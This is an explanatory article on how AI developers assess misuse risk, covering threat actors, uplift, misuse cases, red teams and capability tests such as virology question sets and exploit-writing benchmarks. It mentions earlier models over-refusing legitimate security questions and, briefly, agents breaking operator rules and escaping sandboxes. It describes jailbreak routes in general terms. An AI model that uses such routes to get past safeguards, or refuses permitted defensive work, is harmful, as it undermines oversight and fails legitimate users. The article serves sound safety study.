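# Assessing misuse and dual-use risk of AI models: misuse cases, red-team reports and safeguards

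## Misuse, dual use and how an assessment runs

In a misuse assessment, the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model works out what harm people could deliberately do with it. The developer asks who might try, how much the model would help them, and whether its safeguards reduce that help enough to justify release. Most of the models assessed are large language models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Some of the harms are ordinary crimes such as fraud, but developers have concentrated on two rarer dangers, attacks on important computer systems and the making of biological weapons, because a single success could hurt a great many people.

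These assessments already affect how developers release models. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### The terms

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model with the intent to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on AI that matches highly skilled people across most tasks, separates misuse from other ways AI can do damage. A hacker who directs a model to attack a power company is misusing it. If an AI agent that runs the grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs repair, that is a mistake. If a model knowingly acts against its developer's intent, that is misalignment. The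 categories can overlap, but they need different remedies. To prevent misuse, the developer has to plan for a human opponent who adapts.

Knowledge or an ability is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Lock-picking, for example, is equally useful to locksmiths and burglars. A man who takes a locksmithing course in order to rob houses is misusing the course, even though his classmates get the same lessons.

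Assessors have to decide which threat actor to plan for, meaning the person or group they imagine attempting the harm. They describe this actor by skill, money, time and motive, because a safeguard that stops one actor may not stop another. For example, a lock that stops a bored teenager with a screwdriver may hardly slow a professional crew with a week to prepare.

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools available. Suppose a teenager can open two doors in ten after an afternoon with library books, and six in ten after an afternoon with a tutor. The tutor's uplift is four doors in ten, not six, because the teenager could already open two with the books. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what other models and tools already make possible. If nine shops in a town sell crowbars, a tenth adds little marginal risk, though the absolute risk,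 the total from all ten shops, may still be high.

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or closing the accounts of abusive users. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model with safeguards to answer a request it should refuse. A red team tries to find such weaknesses before attackers do. It probes a model or its safeguards as an adversary would and reports what it finds. Residual risk is the chance of misuse that remains once all the safeguards are in place.

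### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

When a model lists the security flaws in a piece of software, the same list can help a defender repair them or an attacker break in. This problem is central to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The model usually has no way to check whether the code is really the user's.

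Refusing all such requests would mostly hurt defenders who follow the rules. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions had created friction for good-faith work, and according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), some of its security partners had found earlier models refusing dual-use questions. OpenAI responded with trusted access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The developer then judges the person making the request rather than the request itself, so attackers will try to defeat the identity check.

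Virology poses the same difficulty. To make a live vaccine, researchers weaken a virus until it no longer causes serious disease but still prompts the body to build immunity. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) pointed out that many of the methods for doing this can also have offensive applications. A student, a vaccine maker and a would-be weapon maker might therefore ask a model the same question in the same words. However, someone with a good answer about a virus still has to do much laboratory work before they can cause harm, whereas a working attack on software can be ready to use as soon as the model has written it.

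The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, has described attempts to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data. The Forum judges that removing everything with a possible harmful use would severely degrade the model for science, medicine and security. A model may also develop a dangerous ability by combining material that looked harmless item by item. Most developers therefore leave the knowledge in and try to control who can access it. If a control is based on the wording of requests, a strict version will block legitimate users such as vaccine researchers (false positives), and a lax one will let weapon makers through.

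### Two precedents

Biologists faced this problem before AI developers did. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined it after the 2001 terrorist attacks increased fears about biological weapons. The Council borrowed the phrase "dual use" from arms control, where it meant civilian technology with military uses. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons bans their development but permits research for peaceful or protective purposes, so whether an experiment is lawful can depend on its purpose. The Council concluded that nobody could draw the line between legitimate and prohibited research in advance or confirm it by monitoring from a distance. It also thought it futile to restrict access to pathogens and biological techniques as governments do with nuclear material, because the pathogens and techniques had already spread too widely.

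The National Research Council made modest recommendations. It wanted scientists to govern themselves and the government to stay out of scientific publishing. It identified seven types of "experiments of concern", including work that would make an infectious agent more lethal or a vaccine useless, and asked that local biosafety committees, which already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 US institutions, approve them first. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fink Report* explains that a new national advisory board would complete the system. The Council's report got that nickname from Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. Under the scheme, reviewers assess particular experiments rather than whole subjects, and can ask the researcher what the work is for. The Council recognised that the scheme had an obvious gap, since rules for American researchers alone would have little effect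 when others had the same tools.

OpenAI's decision in February 2019 not to release the full version of GPT-2 was an early case of a developer holding back a language model over misuse. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and fraudulent email. It released a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. It also admitted that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work. MIT Technology Review reported that August that some researchers thought the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

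In May 2019 OpenAI moved to what it called staged release, publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and studying the effects of each. It justified releasing the next version, with 345 million parameters, partly with an argument from marginal risk, that many others could already train something similar. Meanwhile, outside partners studied the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half its size. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

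OpenAI released the full model in November. It reasoned that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the next-largest version's, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while conceding that it could not know of every threat. Neither point is very strong evidence by itself. The credibility survey measured how convincing readers found the text, not how much a propagandist would gain from it. For most of those nine months, the public had only the smaller versions, so there was little opportunity to observe misuse of the full one. GPT-2 also had no refusals or filters, so withholding the model was the main safeguard. That safeguard ended permanently when OpenAI put the parameters online for anyone to download and alter.

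### The chain of assessment

Developers now go through more steps between training a model and releasing it. Suppose a developer has a new model that writes software well, and worries that an unskilled person could use it to break into the networks of small firms.

An assessment begins with a misuse case, a written account of who could do what harm with the model, by which steps, and where the model would help. For example, the threat actor might be a lone fraudster with a few hundred dollars and a month of free evenings. He has to choose a firm, get into its network, take something of value and collect the money. The model might help a great deal with the second step and hardly at all with the last. Testers use the misuse case to list the abilities they need to measure. The developer uses it to help set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will need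 stronger safeguards.

In the capability test, testers check whether the model has those abilities. They cannot attack a real firm, so they use proxy tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. They prefer to test a version of the model with its safeguards off, since refusals would hide what it can do. They also try to get its best performance, because a determined criminal would do the same. If the model falls well short of the threshold, the developer can argue that it cannot give serious help and needs no special protection. Otherwise, the safeguard designers receive a list of the steps on which it helped.

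Developers then choose measures to block those steps. They may train the model to refuse, add a classifier (a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful), or restrict some functions to vetted users. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically use several layers, so that one can catch what another misses. The result is a protected system and a set of claims about what the protection will stop.

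A red team tests those claims by trying to break the safeguards. According to Shah and colleagues, capability tests show whether safeguards are necessary, and red teaming shows whether they are sufficient. A red team's failure is weak evidence that the safeguards are sufficient if real attackers would try for longer, so Shah and colleagues recommend giving the team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, and keeping it separate from the staff who built them. The red team provides a record of which attacks succeeded and how much effort they took.

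The assessors estimate the residual risk from this record and the earlier results. They have to judge how many people like the fraudster exist, how many would persist after a refusal, and how much damage the successful ones would do. This is the least developed step in the assessment. Red teams can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous ability, but Shah and colleagues write that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

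The estimate goes to whoever decides on release, often as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer can release the system to everyone, start with a small group of known customers, or wait for better safeguards. Besides the risk, it has to weigh the benefits users would lose if release were limited or delayed and, in some places, its legal duties.

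After release, the developer monitors use because attackers find new jailbreaks and safeguards that held in testing can weaken. If the monitoring staff notice fraudsters using the model in a way nobody foresaw, the misuse case was incomplete and the assessment starts again from that first step. Such an omission is hard to catch earlier because the testers measure only the abilities on their list, and the red team mostly attacks the safeguards built around that list.

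### Who does the work and what they publish

Developers do most misuse assessments because they have the model first and control access to the version without safeguards. Their own teams know how the model works but may share the blind spots of the people who built it, so many developers also hire outside red teams with expertise in biology or computer security. Some pay rewards to anyone who reports a new jailbreak.

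Governments have set up their own testing bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, as it explains in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The institute argues that repeated tests let a government track changes in capabilities and safeguards and adjust its response. State bodies can also study sensitive risks in classified settings, a role described in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Independent evaluators, including specialist firms and academics, have no product to sell, but they usually depend on the developer for access.

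This work reaches the public in several kinds of document. A system card, published with a model, is the developer's account of the model's tests and safeguards. In a periodic risk report, a developer argues how much risk all its models pose together. Developers sometimes also publish the argument for a single set of safeguards, as Anthropic did for its Claude 4 models when it explained why it thought the residual risk was sufficiently low. Government institutes and independent evaluators publish their own assessments, which readers can compare with the developer's.

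Threat intelligence reports describe how people have misused a developer's models and how its staff responded. More developers now regularly publish details of cyber threats, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These reports cover only what the developer noticed and chose to disclose. Some findings are also deliberately left out of all these documents, because a full description of a weakness would help attackers as much as defenders.

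## How a misuse case is built

Software engineers began writing misuse cases twenty years before OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2. They already had the use case, a short description of how someone uses a system to do something, such as check a balance at a cash machine. In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, McDermott and Fox (1999) adapted it into the abuse case, which describes a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that ends in harm. They count an interaction as complete only once someone has been harmed, so an intruder seeing a secret key is not an abuse case unless he goes on to do something like post the key on a public website.

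McDermott and Fox described each actor by resources, skills and long-term objectives. Their example was an online laboratory for teaching computer security. One possible attacker, the "script kiddie", works alone with tools that other people made and will spend about 24 hours on the attempt. Another, the "Nazgul", works for an organisation with a budget, can design operating systems and ciphers, and may spend up to 90 days. A short encryption key might be enough to stop the script kiddie but not the Nazgul. McDermott and Fox suggested testing a system by having a team with the same skills and resources as the actor try to misuse it.

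The term "misuse case" comes from Sindre and Opdahl (2000), in *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases*. In a later paper, *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, they proposed a form for writing one. The analyst describes how the misuser succeeds, the "capture points" where somebody could prevent or detect the misuse, the misuser's profile, the worst outcome, and the people who would lose by it. The analyst also lists the conditions the misuse depends on, because a defender can stop it by changing any of them. In their example, a crook steals the password of an online shop's operator, who can log on over the network. If the operator could log on only at the machine itself, the crook would have to find another way in. AI developers use "misuse" only for deliberate harm, whereas Sindre and Opdahl also counted some accidents.

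AI developers kept the actor, the path and the harm, but changed the rest because a model differs from a shop's website. Someone attacking the shop needs a flaw in its system or a privilege he should not have, and the attack harms the shop and its customers. A fraudster who uses a model to write a polite business letter may not need a flaw in the model, and his victim may never have used it. Most of his scheme takes place in his email account and at a bank, so the misuse case has to cover steps that the developer can't see or block.

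Sindre and Opdahl told analysts to start by listing what legitimate users want from the system, since "if there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse". Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, so developers tend to start with a harm they fear and work back to the abilities that would make it easier. They also have to ask what someone trying to cause that harm could do without the model, a question that hardly arises when the target is the system itself.

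### The fields

The first field is the threat actor, and one model ability may require considering several actors. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that finds software flaws automatically, which a criminal organisation and a government would use differently. What counts as help depends on the actor, because an explanation that saves a beginner a month may not help an expert. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers concentrate on low-skilled attackers when they set thresholds for cyber risk. They generally leave out the most skilled and best-funded groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm.

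The intended harm has to be specific enough to measure, for instance in deaths, money or days without electricity. The steps towards it then follow in the order in which the actor would have to take them. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain. A failure at any step ends the attempt, so the chance that the whole scheme succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

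Here p₂ is the chance that someone who has completed step 1 also completes step 2, and so on. A scheme whose three steps have chances of 80%, 5% and 50% succeeds 2% of the time. A model that raises the first chance from 80% to 96% lifts the total only to 2.4%, while one that raises the second from 5% to 20%, about the same gain in percentage points, lifts it to 8%. So developers look for the bottleneck, the step at which the largest share of the remaining attempts fail. The Forum advises them to direct their safety work at the steps where the model would remove the biggest obstacles.

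The next two fields record what the model adds at the bottleneck and what search engines, textbooks, hired help and older models already offer there. Comparing them gives the uplift. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that criminals may already have tools that suit them better than a model. It adds that existing controls, such as those on dual-use materials, may do much more to determine the real risk.

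The next step is to assess how the scheme might be detected, for example through an odd purchase, a suspicious victim or an alarm at a bank. Detection also limits the harm, since a criminal who has to repeat a small attack many times gives the police many chances to catch him.

Finally, the analyst estimates how likely the harm is and how large it would be. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company sometimes roughly estimates expected damages (the sum of each harm's probability times its size). At other times it reasons informally.

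### The American guidelines

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included most of these fields in its misuse guidelines (NIST AI 800-1, second draft, January 2025). The institute wants developers to start before they train a model. They first forecast the model's abilities from similar models already in use, noting how often people misuse those models and how well their safeguards work. They then write a list of "threat profiles", each of which identifies the actor, the chain of tasks, how the model's abilities are relevant to each task, and the harm.

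For every profile, developers estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm, measured against the tools the actor already has. The institute asks them to consider how many such people may exist, what physical obstacles they face and how well society could defend itself. It also suggests that developers record why they think their list covers enough and compare past predictions with what similar models led to. Over time, this comparison would show whether a developer's forecasts were accurate.

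The guidelines are voluntary, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. According to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST revised the first draft, from July 2024, after comments from more than 70 experts. The revision put more emphasis on marginal risk and added long appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the status from that date as "processing consultation".

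The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its recent work includes NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA. That guidance covers AI agents that break their operator's rules without being told to, so it does not replace the misuse guidelines.

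### Two ways to choose scenarios

The Frontier Model Forum's cyber method usually begins with the worst outcomes. Developers consult specialists, run workshops and study past disasters such as the Morris worm of 1988 and NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. From this they write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses he exploits, his techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated damage. They can take the stages from the security industry's existing catalogues of how attackers behave.

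The Forum wants developers to state their assumptions, including the tools and skills an attack requires, and suggests linking each scenario to particular tests. One test it mentions, SWE-bench Verified, measures whether a model can repair ordinary software, so a high score is only indirect evidence that the model could help someone break into a network.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with catastrophic outcomes, then identifies the threat scenarios that could cause each one, and then the abilities a model would need to contribute. Meta argues that this order makes sense because the outcomes stay much the same while models' abilities keep changing. To be included, an outcome must pass four tests. Meta must be able to trace and simulate a path to it; it must be devastating on a large scale; nobody must be able to cause it now, at that scale and cost, without general-purpose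 AI; and its effects must be either immediate or impossible to put right.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute treats existing tools as a baseline to compare with the risk once the model exists, whereas Meta uses them to decide whether a harm belongs on its list at all. Meta excludes a crime that criminals can already commit just as widely and cheaply with those tools, before anyone estimates its size. It also excludes harms that build up slowly and could still be put right. Meta says that other safety processes deal with such harms. It withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check where it thinks the bottlenecks are.

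### Anthropic's case for biological weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic published its reasoning about known biological and chemical weapons, treating newly designed ones separately. The actors in this case are individuals or small groups with modest resources who want to commit mass murder. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry describe them as people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The fear is that a model could provide the expertise they lack.

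Anthropic expects making a biological weapon to take months because the work is complex. It thinks a non-expert would probably need substantial help throughout, with dozens of queries over weeks or months. Much of its planning depends on this estimate. If it is right, a jailbreak that works for only one afternoon, or that makes the model's answers worse, is of little use to an attacker, so Anthropic can concentrate on jailbreaks that work across the whole subject and leave the answers good. The estimate also supports Anthropic's argument that the residual risk is low.

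Anthropic acknowledges that the estimate may be wrong, because somebody might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out with no further help. The company thinks a person with months to spend is far more likely to keep coming back with questions, but it does not claim to be confident. It says its classifiers are also meant to block brief requests, though it is less sure of that protection. There is little evidence for either view. In Anthropic's own trial, people had two days to write a plan, so the trial could not measure how often they would have needed the model while carrying it out. Experts also disagree about how much hands-on skill matters.

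The attacker could get his months of help in several ways. Anthropic considers a publicly known jailbreak the most likely. He could also find a private jailbreak himself, buy one, exploit a trusted customer's access, steal the model, or piece together answers to harmless-looking questions. Anthropic has blacked out one further route.

Within this category, Anthropic prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic. Diseases have caused some of the worst catastrophes in history, so the expected harm is substantial even if few people ever try. A chemical attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, and the authorities could catch him first. Anthropic also thinks a lack of knowledge and skill is a large part of what holds biological attackers back, and a model can remove that kind of obstacle. It sets nuclear and radiological weapons aside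 for now because the main obstacle is getting the materials.

This reasoning depends on an exception to one of Anthropic's rules. The company gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to think AI will change the pattern. It says that terrorists have seldom used chemical or biological weapons, and that those attacks caused limited casualties. The case for making an exception for biology is strong if potential attackers have mostly lacked knowledge, but weaker if they have mostly lacked interest or laboratory skills, because a model that answers questions would then change less.

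### A worked example

A fraud scheme shows how the fields relate to each other, and its details are safe to publish. A man with no technical training, $500 and three months of free evenings wants money. He plans to email small firms, posing as one of their suppliers, and persuade them to pay a false invoice for $10,000. In the table, "existing tools" include search engines, letter templates and older AI models. All the numbers are invented, and each percentage is out of the firms that reached that step.

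| Step | With existing tools (invented) | With the new model (invented) | Who might notice | Question for the testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find firms and learn who supplies them | 200 firms | 400 firms | Probably nobody | How many firms can a beginner match to a supplier in one evening? |
| 2. Get a reply to the first email | 20% | 30% | Email filters; the model's developer | Do accounts clerks answer more of the emails written with the model? |
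| 3. Stay convincing when the clerk asks questions | 5% | 20% | The clerk | How many questions does it take before a clerk becomes suspicious? |
| 4. Get paid before anyone phones the real supplier | 25% | 25% | The supplier | Can the model talk a clerk out of phoning? |
| 5. Withdraw the money before the bank freezes it | 40% | 40% | The bank | Is the model any help in moving the money? |
| Successful thefts per fraudster | 0.2 | 2.4 | | |
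| Expected loss per fraudster | $2,000 | $24,000 | | |

With existing tools, the man contacts 200 firms and can expect 40 replies, 2 convinced clerks, 0.5 payments and 0.2 successful thefts, or about one theft for every five such men. With the model, he contacts 400 firms and can expect 120 replies, 24 convinced clerks, 6 payments and 2.4 successful thefts. The model adds $22,000 to the expected loss. If 500 people tried this once a year, it would add $11 million a year. The total would be higher if the model also led people to try who otherwise never would have.

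Step 3 is the bottleneck and also the step where the model helps most. The expected loss grows twelvefold because the model's help multiplies it by 2 at step 1, by 1.5 at step 2 and by 4 at step 3. A safeguard that removed only the help at step 3 would reduce the expected loss from $24,000 to $6,000.

Testers can answer the questions in the last column without committing fraud. For step 3, they could hire accounts clerks, tell them they are in a study, and ask beginners to play the supplier, some with the model and some without. The clerks would be more suspicious than they are at work, but the difference between the two groups would still be informative. For steps 4 and 5, testers would be checking the analyst's guess that the model adds nothing, which may be wrong. One of Meta's three cyber outcomes is large-scale loss through scams, and Meta lists moving money through chains of accounts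 while avoiding money-laundering controls among the abilities that could enable it.

### Where the method can fail

Omissions are especially likely with general-purpose models, because people use them in fields the developer never considered. Meta concedes that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario. New defences can also push attackers towards openings nobody had examined, so Sindre and Opdahl suggested repeating the analysis once the defences were chosen.

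Developers reply that they keep their lists up to date. The Frontier Model Forum wants them to revise their cases as reports of real attacks come in. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests letting experts experiment freely with unfinished versions of a model to look for uses that nobody listed. Revision should work reasonably well for fraud, which happens often enough for a developer to learn from early cases, but it works much less well for a pandemic, since the first case may be the catastrophe. Anthropic says that such events give little early warning, and it tries to prevent them by refusing a broad range of requests on the relevant topics. These refusals help against an unforeseen method only if it involves a topic already on the list.

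The method also relies on a small number of experts. Much of what specialists know about weapons is secret, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that developers may have no access to the people who know it. Anthropic developed its biological case with advice from the consulting firm Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum. Deloitte also supplied staff to red-team the model and graded the trial in which people wrote weapons plans, and SecureBio helped write some of the tests. If these advisers are wrong about which step is hardest, their tests may well contain the same mistake, and developers who attend the same workshops may come to share it.

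The developers mainly respond by bringing in more sources. Meta says that for some catastrophic risks it has to work with government officials, who have the specific knowledge needed. Anthropic is working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends using real data and case studies alongside expert opinion. These steps are sensible, but there is little real data on biological attacks, so assessments of them rely most heavily on expert judgement, and the same lack of data makes that judgement hardest to check.

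Finally, a focus on rare disasters can draw attention away from common crimes. Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few threats lets it build better safeguards than it could by covering many, and that some of those safeguards will be useful against other threats. Other teams at the company work on everyday harms, including cyberattacks and threats to child safety. The U.S. AI Safety Institute has broader guidelines, which cover weapons, sexual images of children, and intimate images made without consent.

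Expected damages can justify putting rare disasters first, but the result depends heavily on how much a model adds to the probability of a disaster, which nobody knows. Anthropic cites estimates that Covid-19 cost more than $10 trillion. If a model added a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that size, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year, about ninety times the loss from the invented fraud. At 1 in a million, it would be $10 million a year, slightly less than the fraud, and no test of a model can distinguish between those two probabilities.

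## Measuring harmful capability and help to users

Testers use a misuse case to list the abilities they need to check. They can ask the model questions, give it a task to do by itself, have experts work with it, or compare people who have the model with people who do not. Question sets are cheap enough to run on every new model. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers run few of them. Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it may skip such trials for models that do not advance the state of the art, because the results would probably not change its assessment.

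### Question sets

SecureBio, the biosecurity group that helped write some of Anthropic's tests, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety. Its 322 questions come with images and concern practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as why an experiment has failed. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones. Virologists answered questions in their own specialties and could search the internet, but averaged about 22%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

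All-or-nothing marking makes the experts look further behind than they are. Suppose every question had five statements and a test-taker judged each one independently. A person who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), while a model that judged 90.6% correctly would get 61% right (0.906⁵ ≈ 0.61). The model's score would be nearly three times as high, although its lead on individual statements was only 17 points.

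SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score. If a model refused 20 of 100 questions and got 49 of the other 80 right, it would score 61%, whereas counting refusals as wrong would give 49%. Leaving refusals out gives a better estimate of what the model knows but, as SecureBio points out, a poor estimate of what an ordinary user could get from the model with its safeguards on.

The VCT used to separate models clearly. In April 2025 the best of them, OpenAI's o3, scored about 44%, twice the experts' average. The leading models now have similar scores. The four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested scored between 59% and 62%, about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and roughly three points above OpenAI's previous flagship. Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5. With an older version of Anthropic's testing software, Opus 5 had scored higher than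 Mythos 5, 59% to 56%, so changing the software moved the scores about as much as changing the model.

Chance also affects the scores, because 322 questions are a small sample of virology. The standard error of a score near 60% is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 322), or about 2.7 percentage points. Giving every model the same questions somewhat reduces the error in comparisons, but a three-point gap is still weak evidence of a real difference between models. SecureBio also wrote a second version of the VCT that is harder to pass by using shortcuts in the wording. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that version as well, which suggests that shortcuts do not explain its score on the original.

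Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable once it matches the experts' average. This threshold was useful when models fell below it, because a model that could not answer such questions was unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. Every leading model now passes it by a wide margin, and a higher score adds little information because the test leaves out most of what a misuse case describes. Experts wrote the questions and supplied the relevant details, whereas a novice might not know what to ask or which details to mention. The test also doesn't require anyone to act on the answers.

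### Tasks for agents

In an agent test, the model gets a computer, some tools and a time limit, and has to produce something that works. Software attacks suit this format because a program can check the result. For example, testers can hide a file in a practice system and see whether the model breaks in and retrieves it.

Anthropic publishes many such tests for its Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models. Each Fable and Mythos pair is one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic turned the safeguards off for its cyber tests of Mythos 5.1, which was released in September 2026.

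One test measures whether a model can write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to make it do what an attacker wants. Testers give the model a collection of crashes that an earlier Claude model found in the Firefox 147 browser. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, has since fixed the underlying flaws. The model must identify the usable crashes and turn one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It gets a full mark for a working exploit and half a mark for partial control of the program. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in February 2026, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, which followed in April, produced 181 working exploits. By September, Mythos 5.1 was succeeding in 98% of attempts.

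Another test, OSS-Fuzz, covers about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets no hint about where the flaws are. It scores 0.2 for a crash that corrupts memory and 1.0 for an exploit that takes control of what the program does next.

| Anthropic's test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| OSS-Fuzz: attempts that found any flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
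| OSS-Fuzz: times the model took full control | 4 | 13 | 17 |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws, but the Mythos models are much better at exploiting them. An assessor who tested only for finding flaws would miss this difference. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could be large in a misuse case where the attacker's bottleneck is turning a known flaw into a working attack.

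ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress by dividing an attack into 16 stages that a program can verify. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.8 stages in runs where it made a single uninterrupted attempt. It achieved a complete exploit in 222 of 410 runs, a total that includes a second set in which the testers prompted it to continue if it gave up early.

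Automatic checks can wrongly count an attack as a success. *ExploitGym*, a collection of several hundred real flaws, found that reaching a secret file was not enough to prove success, since an agent might get there through an easier flaw than the one it had to exploit. It therefore added a second AI agent to judge whether the attack used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model as the one being tested, so it may have repeated that model's mistakes.

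A high score on these tests also doesn't show that a model could successfully attack a real victim. The Firefox test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which stops web pages from reaching the rest of the computer. A criminal would have to get past that too. Vendors have already fixed the flaws in the Firefox and V8 tests, so those exploits don't work on updated software. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 on data up to June 2026, which could have included public discussion of some of the flaws. OSS-Fuzz is better in this respect because the model has to find flaws in fully updated software, but like the other tests, it has nobody watching for intruders. Anthropic says it has not yet seen the model develop a new kind of attack.

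Cyber ranges, which are practice networks, come closer to a full attack because the model must complete a long series of steps. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built three new ranges with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Mythos 5, from June 2026, with an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the autumn. The two did about equally well, and neither completed the institute's hardest range. Because anyone can now download a model that performs like Mythos 5, any estimate of uplift should count that model among the tools an attacker already has.

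Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2, the successor released in November, was even better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The score on the Firefox test is already 98%, so Anthropic will need harder tests to measure the next improvement in writing exploits.

Agent tests in biology are harder to mark because nobody makes what the model designs. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long planning tasks in virology, on which it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. Another test concerns how companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. Mythos 5.1 met all five marking criteria for only one of ten target pathogens. Anthropic intends to drop this test because it thinks the marking may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would not.

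On SecureBio's own screening test, GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%. The two organisations' tests have similar aims but different tasks and marking, so these figures do not show that one developer's model is more dangerous than the other's. OpenAI has also tried a simulated laboratory, which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The model had to plan several weeks of work on harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without human help. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which a lone attacker would not have, and OpenAI has not decided what result would be worrying.

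Tests of persuasion have a similar problem. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, on running an influence campaign, and the model scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher level of concern. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Testing for the fraud in the earlier worked example raises the same difficulty, since a simulated accounts clerk may be much easier to fool than a real one.

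### Exercises with experts

Experts can judge things a program cannot, such as whether a long plan makes sense, and they notice kinds of failure that the test designers did not anticipate. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in biology, chemistry and biosecurity to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it gave rare insights of the kind only a world-leading expert could provide.

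The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the choice of experts can affect the result as much as the model does. None of the experts gave a 4 to this model or to an earlier one.

Anthropic also runs exercises on harmless problems that require similar skills. In the exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models. They had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five pairs had expertise in plant disease. Those two scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best of the other three pairs beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. With only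 five pairs, however, one unusually able biologist could have produced a similar pattern.

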